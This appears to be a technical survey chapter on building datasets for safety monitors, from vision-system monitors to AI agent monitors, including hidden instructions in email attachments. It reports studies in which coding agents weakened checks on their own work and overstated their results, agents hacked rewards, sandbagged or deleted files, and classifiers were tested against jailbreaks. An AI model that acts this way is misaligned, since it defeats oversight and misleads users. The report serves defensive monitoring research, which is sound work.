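The harmless cases need to cover the same conditions as the attacks. They should include legitimate requests for files, such as an auditor asking for last year's accounts, in all three languages and in threads of both lengths. If all the Japanese emails in the dataset were attacks, the monitor could learn to flag any email in Japanese.

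Attackers choose the conditions a monitor faces, so the specification also has to include conditions that are rare today but easy to create, such as Japanese email at a company that almost never receives any. By contrast, a car maker can give little weight to weather that rarely occurs where its cars drive.

### Five classes of threat

A standard list of threat classes can help a team notice what it has left out. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues sorts threats to vision systems into five classes. The table's right-hand column extends them to the hypothetical email assistant.

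| Class | Example from vision | Counterpart for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar data | A network gets an ordinary image wrong | It confuses two customers with the same surname |
| Novel objects | A dog crosses the road, and the network has no category for animals | An email calls for a step that none of its tools can take |
| Changed conditions or sensor faults | Fog, darkness or shifted pixels | Garbled text from a badly scanned letter |
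| Familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes | Pedestrians in winter clothes, after training in summer | A contract written as a string of chat messages |
| Deliberate manipulation | Black lines on the road that an attacker painted to look like lane markings | Instructions hidden in an attachment |

Errors on familiar data are easy to leave out because the inputs don't look threatening. At the time of the survey, the best model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, still misclassified about 9% of familiar images.

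The classes also differ in how the system can respond to an alarm. Software can remove some kinds of noise from an image, and a backup can replace a faulty camera. Neither helps with winter clothes, because the image is already sharp and correct. With a novel object, the system should not rely on the same model for a better answer. The drone monitor checks again at higher resolution, but the network still cannot name an object it has no category for. If test data record the class of each threat, they also show how often each type of response would be needed.

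### Unfamiliar data or actual errors

A list of threats tells the developer which cases to collect, but not which of them the monitor should flag. Much research on vision monitors counts a case as unsafe if it is out-of-distribution, or unlike the monitored model's training data. Other work counts it as unsafe if the model gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for the second definition. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one, the cases that a monitor should accept are

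$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and it should reject all others.

They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar data begin. They brightened the images in a standard test set step by step, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. At the first of these steps, the images already differ from the training data, but the network still gets four out of five right, so a monitor that rejected them all would mostly reject correct answers. Accepting every familiar image is more dangerous, because the monitor would also accept the network's errors on those images.

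To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar data, using the known origin of each image. They tested it on 27 datasets with two networks. For novel objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments. It missed more for changed conditions and deliberate attacks.

These figures depend on how common novel data are in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and all novel ones. In a test with 10,000 images of each type, the network makes 10,600 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses the 600 on familiar images, or 6% of the total. If only 100 novel images appear among 10,000 familiar ones, as might happen in operation, the detector misses 600 of 700 errors, or 86%.

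The choice of label also affects which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the networks' errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar data. Like the runway check on internals, it rejects activations outside the range found in training. Training images that a network gets wrong stretch that range, and one of the networks got 127 of its 50,000 wrong. Removing such images before fitting the monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

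Using unfamiliarity as the target also has advantages, some of which Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. Novel objects have a fairly clear definition, and the model is always wrong about them. Labels for unfamiliarity also remain valid when the developer retrains the model, whereas error labels must be recomputed because each new version makes different errors. Recomputing them is easy if the correct answers are known, but for images from the field they usually aren't.

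Another reason to reject inputs from untested conditions is that a correct answer there may be luck. If nobody has tested a network at night, a few correct answers at night are weak grounds for trusting the next one. A monitor that rejects everything outside the tested conditions does not have to predict individual errors. SMIRK's monitor is required to work this way. According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, checks on inputs work well if the operating conditions have clear limits and the model is reliably free of errors within them. Few vision models meet the second condition.

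Errors are the better label for measuring how much harm a monitor prevents, since the harm comes from errors. But developers can give each case both labels, since the survey notes that both camps use the same test datasets and change only the labels. Developers can do the same for the email assistant. If the assistant ignores a hidden instruction in an email, one label marks the case as an attack and the other marks it as having no error. The security team may still want an alarm so it can block the sender, but an employee waiting for a reply would find that alarm a nuisance.

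### A benchmark with 79 datasets

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to test monitors threat by threat. They built 79 datasets from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. The datasets covered novel objects, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow or rotation, and deliberate attacks. They tested three monitors, one each for the network's inputs, internals and outputs, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

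They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 on novel objects and from −0.23 to 0.19 on images altered by an attack.

Some exceptions show why the results for each threat matter. The input monitor, which reconstructs each image and raises an alarm if the result is poor, scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy artificial snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy artificial fog. A test with only snow would have made it look excellent. On ordinary images, all three monitors made the combined system worse because they cancelled too many correct answers. The traffic-sign network scored 0.96 alone, but between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor.

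The finding is weaker evidence about monitors in general than it sounds. The network had only about 100,000 parameters. For two of the monitors, the researchers also had to choose the alarm thresholds themselves, using only familiar data. The coefficient measures performance at one threshold, so a low score may be due to a bad threshold rather than to the monitor ranking the images badly.

Later work with larger networks got better results for some methods. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, the version of Outside-the-Box fitted to all the training data caught three quarters of the errors on average, though this result is not directly comparable because the labels and the mix of images were different. The 2024 survey still found conflicting results and reached no general conclusion about which methods work. In the 2026 runway tests, results again depended on the threat.

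### Why practitioners struggle to write specifications

Engineers in industry describe the route from hazards to data as much less systematic than it looks. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues conducted ten interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with people who develop or study critical machine-learning systems. The interviewees came from academia and from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges and discussed the themes with a group of 13 researchers, three of whom had also been interviewed.

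Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for data variety or criteria for when a dataset was complete. One had a requirement to collect data in varying weather and did not know what that meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" A requirement that images must contain a road does not specify what sort of road. In practice, people often select data according to unwritten habits that have developed over time. The list of challenges also includes design domains that depend on the available data, as happened when the SMIRK team took its pedestrians from a catalogue.

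Specifying the monitor was difficult for other reasons. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not analyse how it might fail. One said the supplier did not want to reveal the details. Five had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. Several were unsure how a model's confidence relates to whether it is correct. A monitor also uses memory and computing time, which are both scarce in a car.

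Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies give engineers more access to the internals of the models they monitor, link confidence scores to measured performance, and select data by a documented method rather than by habit. They also recommend that the model and the monitor share the safety requirements. One interviewee objected to leaving safety to the monitor alone. The study is small, and contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, so it shows what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are.

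### What laws and standards require

Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards used at their companies gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. ISO 21448 supplements it by covering hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system cannot interpret a scene. Borg and colleagues, working from a draft of ISO 21448, report that engineers first test the system in known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the list, and estimate how likely the car is to meet others. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so it applies to fog and stray dogs but not to lane markings that an attacker has painted on the road.

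Drones fall under aviation rules. In separate guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets similar legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system.

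These requirements do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and to AI systems that are such products themselves. A high-risk system already on the market by its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

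Whether Article 10 covers a monitor therefore depends on the system around it:

- A learned monitor that serves as a safety component of a lift would come under it in August 2028.
- A monitor built into a system that screens job applicants would probably come under it in December 2027, as part of that system.
- Monitors in cars and drones are not directly covered, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for these products to vehicle and aviation law.
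- A misuse monitor for a general chatbot is not covered merely because the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model. The developers of such models have separate duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training content.

Developers who do have to comply lack official instructions for most of the requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who follows the Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to an updated European Parliament briefing, *AI Act* (2025).

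A developer may need sensitive personal data to test whether a monitor misses people of one ethnic group more often than others. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amended AI Act now lets providers and deployers of AI systems in general process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

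### What a list of threats cannot contain

Reviewers can estimate how many problems they have overlooked in a specification, but only under strong assumptions. In the SMIRK project, reviewers read the documents separately and then compared their findings. The review added two missing system requirements, which were that the network must recognise pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance.

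The team also used the separate findings for a capture-recapture estimate, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

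Developers can also check the list against records of operation. If a developer examines 3,000 random emails and each fits a kind on the list, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that unlisted kinds make up less than 0.1% of all email. But if only one email in 10,000 is an attack, attacks make up 0.01% of the total, so every attack could be of an unlisted kind and the bound would still hold.

A specification can include a residual category for inputs unlike anything on the list, but nobody can collect a representative sample of it. Developers can only keep some known kinds of input out of development as stand-ins, as the SMIRK team did with cubes and pyramids. A monitor that rejects them can handle simple shapes it has not seen before, but this is weak evidence about how it would respond to a deer.

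## Collecting real, induced and simulated examples

A specification for the email assistant might call for 300 attacks hidden in Japanese attachments. The company's own mail may contain none, in which case the developer has to write, provoke or simulate them. The table compares the main sources of examples. Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose, such as noise in a camera image.

| Source | Realism | Volume | Labels | Typical bias |
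|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | High | Large, but with few threats | None until someone reviews the cases | Only current users and conditions |
| Cases written by experts | Depends on the writer | Small | Known from the start | Only attacks the experts thought of |
| Unprompted misbehaviour | High | Small | Need careful review | Cases that are easy to find |
| Prompted or planted misbehaviour | Doubtful | Medium | Mostly known, but need checking | Obvious cases, traces of the prompt |
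| Simulation and fault injection | Limited by the simulation | Almost unlimited | Computed automatically | Only effects that someone programmed |

Recorded traffic is the best source of harmless examples because the monitor will mostly process similar traffic. Experts can write attacks that don't yet appear in any log, as security specialists did for the Gemini probes. Language models can write many more, as the next section discusses.

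Most developers combine sources. If every threat comes from experts and every harmless case from the logs, the style of writing becomes a shortcut.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

AI agents sometimes misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 coding agent sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. About 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work without permission. About 1.8% contained severe overselling, in which the agent reported its work as more complete or better tested than it was. Each rate amounts to roughly 160 sessions.

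The cases are far from independent. Almost half of the severe evasion came from one user's sessions, possibly because they contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Evasion was impossible in many other sessions because they had no review process, so the rate in sessions where it was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

Records of model evaluations can also supply examples. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the research organisation METR, contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, most of which METR uses to evaluate new models. METR's staff looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used models to classify some runs. They then reviewed the runs they had found by hand. This produced about 170 runs. The largest groups were 103 runs with reward hacking, in which an agent bypasses or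 ignores a task's constraints, and 32 in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left.

A search like this favours conspicuous cases. It would probably miss an agent that cheated a little, got an ordinary score and used none of the search words. METR warns that the counts don't show how often models behave this way. METR also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and found no unprompted examples of the most severe forms.

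### Misbehaviour on request

METR filled that gap by instructing a model to sandbag, which produced another 1,505 runs. All of them came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its full reasoning and followed the instructions far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen models. A model may ignore an instruction to misbehave, so the instruction alone is not a reliable label for a run.

The agent's written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have given the answer away to any monitor. METR had a second model rewrite those passages so that the agent seemed to be acting on its own initiative. It put the reasoning from unprompted runs through the same editing step, so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs were prompted. Staff checked 100 runs and found no wrong edits, which by the rule of three puts the share of runs with such edits below about 3%.

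With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking was natural and the sandbagging almost entirely prompted, but this may not explain the gap, because the behaviours also differ. Reward hacking usually leaves traces in the agent's code, while sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitors, they detected sandbagging less well and reward hacking about as well as before, although few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

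METR considers many of the prompted examples obvious and expects that a model could hide its intentions better. The 78% may therefore be too high for natural sandbagging, and there are no severe natural cases to check it against. The few natural cases give a noisy estimate. For one monitor, the uncertainty range for AUROC on reward hacking was 0.79 to 0.89. METR concludes that a good result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

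The data are still useful for finding faults in a monitor. In one natural run, an agent tampered with the clock that measured its program's speed, and the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero. A developer can learn from that failure without knowing how common such runs are.

A milder method is to tempt the model without telling it to misbehave. *AutoMonitor-Bench* uses this for two of its three categories. For sycophancy, the researchers asked a model a question with a known answer, then repeated it with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they kept a case only if the model was right without the cue and switched to the suggested answer with it. For specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the real task, they added temptations such as a bonus for finishing today. Two reviewers had to agree that the response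 was gaming and not incompetence.

The benchmark pairs each of its 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless response to the same task. A monitor that reacts only to a suspicious topic would flag both, which would not improve its score. However, the situations that tempt models to misbehave are artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that they prioritized verifiable labels over natural cases.

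### Planting mistakes in harmless runs

Computer-use agents look at the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisActBench, a benchmark for monitors that check each action before the agent performs it. It contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 runs. Of these actions, 1,000 are misaligned: 562 follow malicious instructions on the screen, 210 cause harm by mistake, and 228 have nothing to do with the task.

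The researchers collected the attacks by running six agents on tasks from four existing benchmarks, with malicious instructions placed in web pages, pop-ups and documents. They kept only runs in which the attack succeeded, so every run contains real misbehaviour. However, the data leave out attacks that these agents resisted but that might succeed against another agent.

Harmful mistakes without an attack were much rarer. The runs on existing benchmarks contained 158 misaligned actions that no attacker had caused, and only about a sixth of those were harmful. Instead of waiting for more, the researchers planted them:

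1. An agent completes a harmless task.
2. A language model picks one of 13 types of harmful action, such as deleting a file or changing network settings. It adapts the action to the task and chooses a step where the agent could plausibly go wrong.
3. An agent carries out the harmful action as a separate task.
4. The researchers insert the essential actions into the harmless run and replay it from the start, so that later screens show the consequences.
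5. People check that the run works and is plausible, and discard it if not.

In one example, the user wants the subtitles of a video in a separate file. The agent extracts them, checks the result and then deletes the original video, as if it were tidying up.

By subtraction, about 280 of the 438 misaligned actions that occurred without an attack were planted, including nearly nine in ten of the harmful ones. Ning and colleagues checked whether these were too easy to detect. Their monitor, DeAction, caught 72.5% of the planted actions and 66.5% of the natural ones, and they conclude that planting did not make the cases artificially easy. With samples of this size, however, the planted actions could be anywhere from slightly harder to about 15 percentage points easier to detect. The two groups also contain different behaviour, since most of the natural actions were irrelevant to the task and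 not harmful.

DeAction reads only the actions and the screen. For a monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning, someone would have to write or edit that reasoning to fit the planted action, as METR did.

MisActBench also differs from ordinary use in its mix of cases, as 44% of its actions are misaligned. With that share, about 90% of DeAction's alarms were correct in its best configuration. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If only 1% of actions were misaligned, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in ten was correct.

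### Training on the kinds that are easy to collect

Some kinds of misbehaviour are much easier to collect examples of than others. Public datasets contain thousands of pairs of secure and insecure programs, for instance, but developers have to construct examples of specification gaming carefully. They would save a lot of work if training a monitor on the kinds that are easy to collect also taught it to recognise the others.

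The researchers behind *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested this with 153,581 training examples, which shared no responses with the test set. They dropped the requirement for pairs in order to collect so many. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the whole collection and on single categories, and repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. These are the larger model's miss rates:

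| Training data | Safety violations in code | Safety violations in answers | Gaming in code | Gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 17% | 43% | 37% |
| Safety violations in code | 0.3% | 34% | 90% | 56% |
| Sycophancy in answers | 6% | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| All training data | 0.4% | 13% | 78% | 42% |

Training on insecure code almost eliminated misses on insecure code but doubled the miss rate for gaming in code. The monitor probably learned to treat code without security flaws as harmless, but a program can game its test without having security flaws. Training on everything did not solve the problem.

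A monitor can reach a low miss rate by flagging nearly everything, so the low miss rate in the sycophancy row may not be a true exception. After this training, the smaller model's false-alarm rates rose to between 64% and 93%.

These experiments show that a developer can't assume transfer, but they don't show that it is impossible, because they used small models and one training method. A test containing only insecure code would also have missed the harm from training on insecure code.

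### Degrading inputs on purpose

With cameras, developers can produce difficult cases by spoiling good images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, turn this into a method for training monitors:

1. List the conditions that could affect the monitored model, such as fog and rain, and write transformations that imitate their effects.
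2. Apply the transformations to clean images at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Run the monitored model on each degraded dataset and record its accuracy.
4. Label each dataset with the safety level that this accuracy allows.
5. Pool the images and divide them into training and test sets.
6. Train the monitor to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test it on the images set aside.

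They demonstrated the method on a network that reads speed-limit signs and gets 98% of them right in clean images. For haze, they mixed each pixel $x$ with a fog colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\epsilon = 1$ only the fog colour remains. For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. After inspecting the results, they reduced the maximum strengths to avoid unrealistic images.

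The researchers applied 25 combinations of haze and blur, using five strengths of each, to 4,110 photographs. This produced 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. The network was at least 70% accurate on 15 datasets, which the researchers classed as safe for normal driving. On seven it was between 40% and 70% accurate, so the car should drive more slowly. On the other three it was below 40%, so the car should stop or hand over to a person. The correct speed limit was known from the original photograph, so nobody had to label an image by hand.

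The trained monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the right level. Always answering "normal" would have scored about 60%. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so nearly every test image had other versions of the same photograph in the training set. The training set also included all 25 combinations of haze and blur. A harder test would have kept every version of some photographs, and some combinations of haze and blur, out of training.

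The labels describe conditions, not individual errors. If the network reads 72% of the signs in a dataset correctly, every image in that dataset counts as safe for normal driving, including the 28% it misreads. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how many misread signs the monitor would catch. The labels also depend on the limits the developer sets. Vardal and colleagues point out that different limits could cause more missed dangers, or so many false warnings that people ignore the monitor or turn it off.

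The experiment also didn't test the monitor in real fog. The artificial haze is uniform, whereas real fog usually hides distant objects more than near ones, and a raindrop may blur only one part of the lens. Vardal and colleagues leave realistic, uneven effects to further work. A developer could start with a few hundred photographs taken in fog and check whether the sign reader's accuracy falls as it does on the artificial images. If it doesn't, the labels are wrong for real fog, even if the monitor has learned them well.

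Developers can also degrade text. METR had a language model rewrite agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in mixed languages, imitating reasoning that models had produced in practice. The original labels stayed valid because the agents' actions had not changed. The monitors performed about as well on the rewritten versions as on the originals.

### Deciding what counts as misbehaviour

For most data on agents, someone has to judge whether a case is a threat. In MisActBench, one annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Three people then labelled each remaining action independently, and the majority decided. Researchers often measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

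$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected if people assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.84. Given the label proportions in MisActBench, two annotators agreed on roughly nine actions in ten. They disagreed mainly about how serious a harm was.

High agreement among annotators shows that they applied the rules consistently, but the rules may still be wrong for a particular use. The annotators had instructions to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly serve the user's task. In one run, the agent closed a file window before copying a code repository. DeAction flagged this as unhelpful, while the annotators accepted it as tidying up before the next step. The alarm counts as false in the benchmark, but it could have been correct under stricter rules.

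Reviewers' expertise also matters. Two PhD students with training in psychology and data science reviewed the specification gaming cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, and the tasks included digital forensics and medical ethics. They may have agreed on some cases that a specialist would have judged differently.

Deception is especially hard to label because it depends on more than whether a statement is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that several proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own.

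One response is a more detailed rubric. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives a model judge ten innocent explanations to consider first, such as an ordinary error or open fiction. The judge then decides whether any deception came from the model itself, its instructions or someone else's content, and returns "none" if the evidence doesn't clearly point to deception. Prompted misbehaviour would often fall under instructions, so a dataset that records the source lets a developer test prompted and unprompted misbehaviour separately.

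Rubrics also differ in how they label a model that changes its mind. Under *Confidently Deceptive*, a model that considers deceiving someone and decides against it is not deceptive. Under Transluce's rubric, an agent that makes a false claim and later corrects it has still oversold its work. Developers should therefore check the definitions before merging labels from different datasets.

Model judges can label thousands of long records, but even a small error rate matters when misbehaviour is rare. If Transluce's judge had wrongly flagged 1% of 8,600 sessions, it would have added about 86 false cases, compared with the roughly 160 severe cases reported for each behaviour. To prevent this, the team revised its rubric after reading samples and had a second model argue against every severe verdict. Its judges also had more trouble with omissions than with active misbehaviour, because finding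 something missing requires checking the whole session.

A judge's verdicts also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence reduced its miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false-alarm rate from 32% to 50%. Rewording the prompt could therefore change a large share of a dataset's labels.

It makes sense for a judge to avoid false accusations when the aim is to count incidents. In test data, however, the cases it misses stay in the harmless set, and a monitor that catches them appears to raise false alarms. For the MALT dataset, METR reviewed 1,014 harmless runs by hand and presumed another 8,229 to be harmless, with an estimated label error of 6%. That would be about 490 wrong labels, more than all the natural misbehaviour in the dataset. If those mislabelled runs do contain misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would appear to have a 6%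 false-alarm rate on the presumed-harmless runs, above the 5% that METR says its staff could handle. METR therefore reports its monitors' results only on the reviewed runs.

### Privacy limits on user traffic

The companies that run the products hold the most representative traffic, and it contains users' private data, so outside researchers have to use whatever data they can get. Transluce's public dataset and internal sessions, for example, may not resemble the work of programmers in general.

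The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts companies from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and forbids them from keeping the data longer than necessary. The email assistant's traffic would also include messages from customers who never chose to use it. The amended AI Act's exception for sensitive data covers detecting and correcting bias, so it does not give developers a general permission to collect threats.

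Removing names and addresses reduces the risk to users but can distort the data. If the developer replaces every name in the recorded emails with a placeholder but leaves the invented names in attacks written by experts, a monitor could learn that an email with a placeholder is harmless. METR's precaution of putting every record through the same editing step would help here too. But the monitor will process real names once deployed, and redaction may remove a detail needed to detect an attack, such as an outside address that differs from a colleague's by one letter.

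A company can also run the monitor on live traffic, keep only the scores and delete the messages. Scores from mostly harmless traffic are enough to estimate how many alarms a given threshold would raise. But nobody can later check whether a high-scoring message was a threat, or run a new monitor on the same traffic.

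## Generating synthetic training data

Developers often have a language model write the training data because threats are rare in recorded traffic, experts write examples slowly, and privacy rules limit what a company may keep. The generated examples are cheap, and they come with labels because the developer asks for either a harmful or a harmless conversation. However, the monitor may learn how one model writes about threats, and real threats may look different.

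### The usual recipe

Most projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. Define the concept the monitor should detect, with a description of each class.
2. List the kinds of conversation in which it can occur.
3. Have a language model write examples of both classes for every kind, ideally in pairs that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe.
4. Filter out ambiguous and off-topic examples, and those that a single word gives away.
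5. Check a sample of the labels by hand or with a second model.
6. Remove anything that duplicates or closely resembles a test case.

For the hypothetical email assistant, a contrasting pair could be two copies of one email thread that differ only in the text of the attached invoice. In one copy, the invoice contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the customer list to an outside address. In the other, it contains a request for the recipient to forward the invoice to the accounts department. The sender, topic and language are the same in both, so the monitor cannot use them to tell the copies apart.

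In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too heavily on certain words, so they instead asked it for varied situations and then for messages that fit each one. The messages were in English, French, German or Hindi, ran from about 20 to about 200 words, and had a casual, polite, angry or vulnerable tone.

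GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a simple classifier that uses only which words a message contains, and used it to remove examples whose stakes could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

A probe trained on one language, length or tone did about as well on the others. However, the probe still relied on some individual words even after the data was filtered. It flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

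Dropping ambiguous messages makes the labels more reliable, but a deployed monitor still has to classify such messages. McKenzie and colleagues applied the same filter to their test data, so their results measure performance on fairly clear cases.

### Writing data from rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns a written policy into data for training classifiers. These classifiers block requests and answers that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The policy, called a constitution, lists forbidden and allowed topics. The chemical weapons version, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of household chemicals.

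A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. A second model removes refusals. The team then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, alone and in combination. It also adds harmless text collected from contractors, not users.

The harmless list has three groups:

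- Harmless chemistry, such as how batteries work.
- Harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as writing ransomware. This monitor should ignore them because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons.
- Harmless requests on other subjects. Some of these borrow words from the forbidden list, such as "purification of natural gas" and "developing release systems for a computer program".

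Adding data generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help catch attacks because the team sets its thresholds to keep false alarms below a limit. If a classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, the team has to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through. Leaving out any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms further by adding rules for harmless topics that an earlier version had blocked.

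The team also had a model invent new attacks, which improved an early version of the classifiers. They left these attacks out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels unreliable. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that every generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor system, which uses the same method to generate data. It adds activation probes to the classifiers, which are fine-tuned language models. Larger training sets had substantially improved the 2025 classifiers, but the probes stopped improving once they were trained on about a quarter of the available data. The researchers tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, none of whom had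 contributed to the training data. A probe that had learned only the habits of particular attackers would therefore have done badly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

### How many examples a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how quickly probes improve with more synthetic data. He compared three concepts:

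- **High-stakes**: the situation could lead to serious harm. The four test sets come from McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Harmful**: the assistant's reply could harm a person. There are four test sets, and in three of them each prompt appears with both a harmful and a harmless reply.
- **Instruction**: the reply does what the user asked. There are six test sets, each with a different failure, such as refusing without reason, contradicting a document the user supplied or answering an earlier question again.

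The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations, half from each class. Four language models generated the training data, writing 600 examples for each concept with each of two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition and one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty found no duplicates or near-duplicates of test conversations in the generated data.

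He then trained probes on 10 to 590 examples, with eight random draws for each training set size. He did this for four monitored models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The table below shows the AUROC for the largest, Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators. The last column gives the result of training on conversations from the same sources as the test set.

| Concept | Detailed prompt, 10 examples | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 | General prompt, 590 | Same source as test |
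|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Probes for the first two concepts had almost stopped improving at 80 examples, while the instruction probes still had a long way to go. To compare them on one scale, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC $A$ as a function of the number of examples $n$:

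$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

$L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When $n = m$, the fraction equals half of $U - L$, so $m$ is the number of examples needed for half of the possible improvement. Checkervarty calls it the **half-gain size**. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

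On this curve, a developer who wants 90% of the gain needs $n = m \cdot 9^{1/k}$, which is nine times the half-gain size if $k$ is 1 and three times if $k$ is 2.

The concept and the test set together explained 42–45% of the variation in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the monitored model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. A better prompt mainly raised the level a probe eventually reached, as the instruction row of the table shows.

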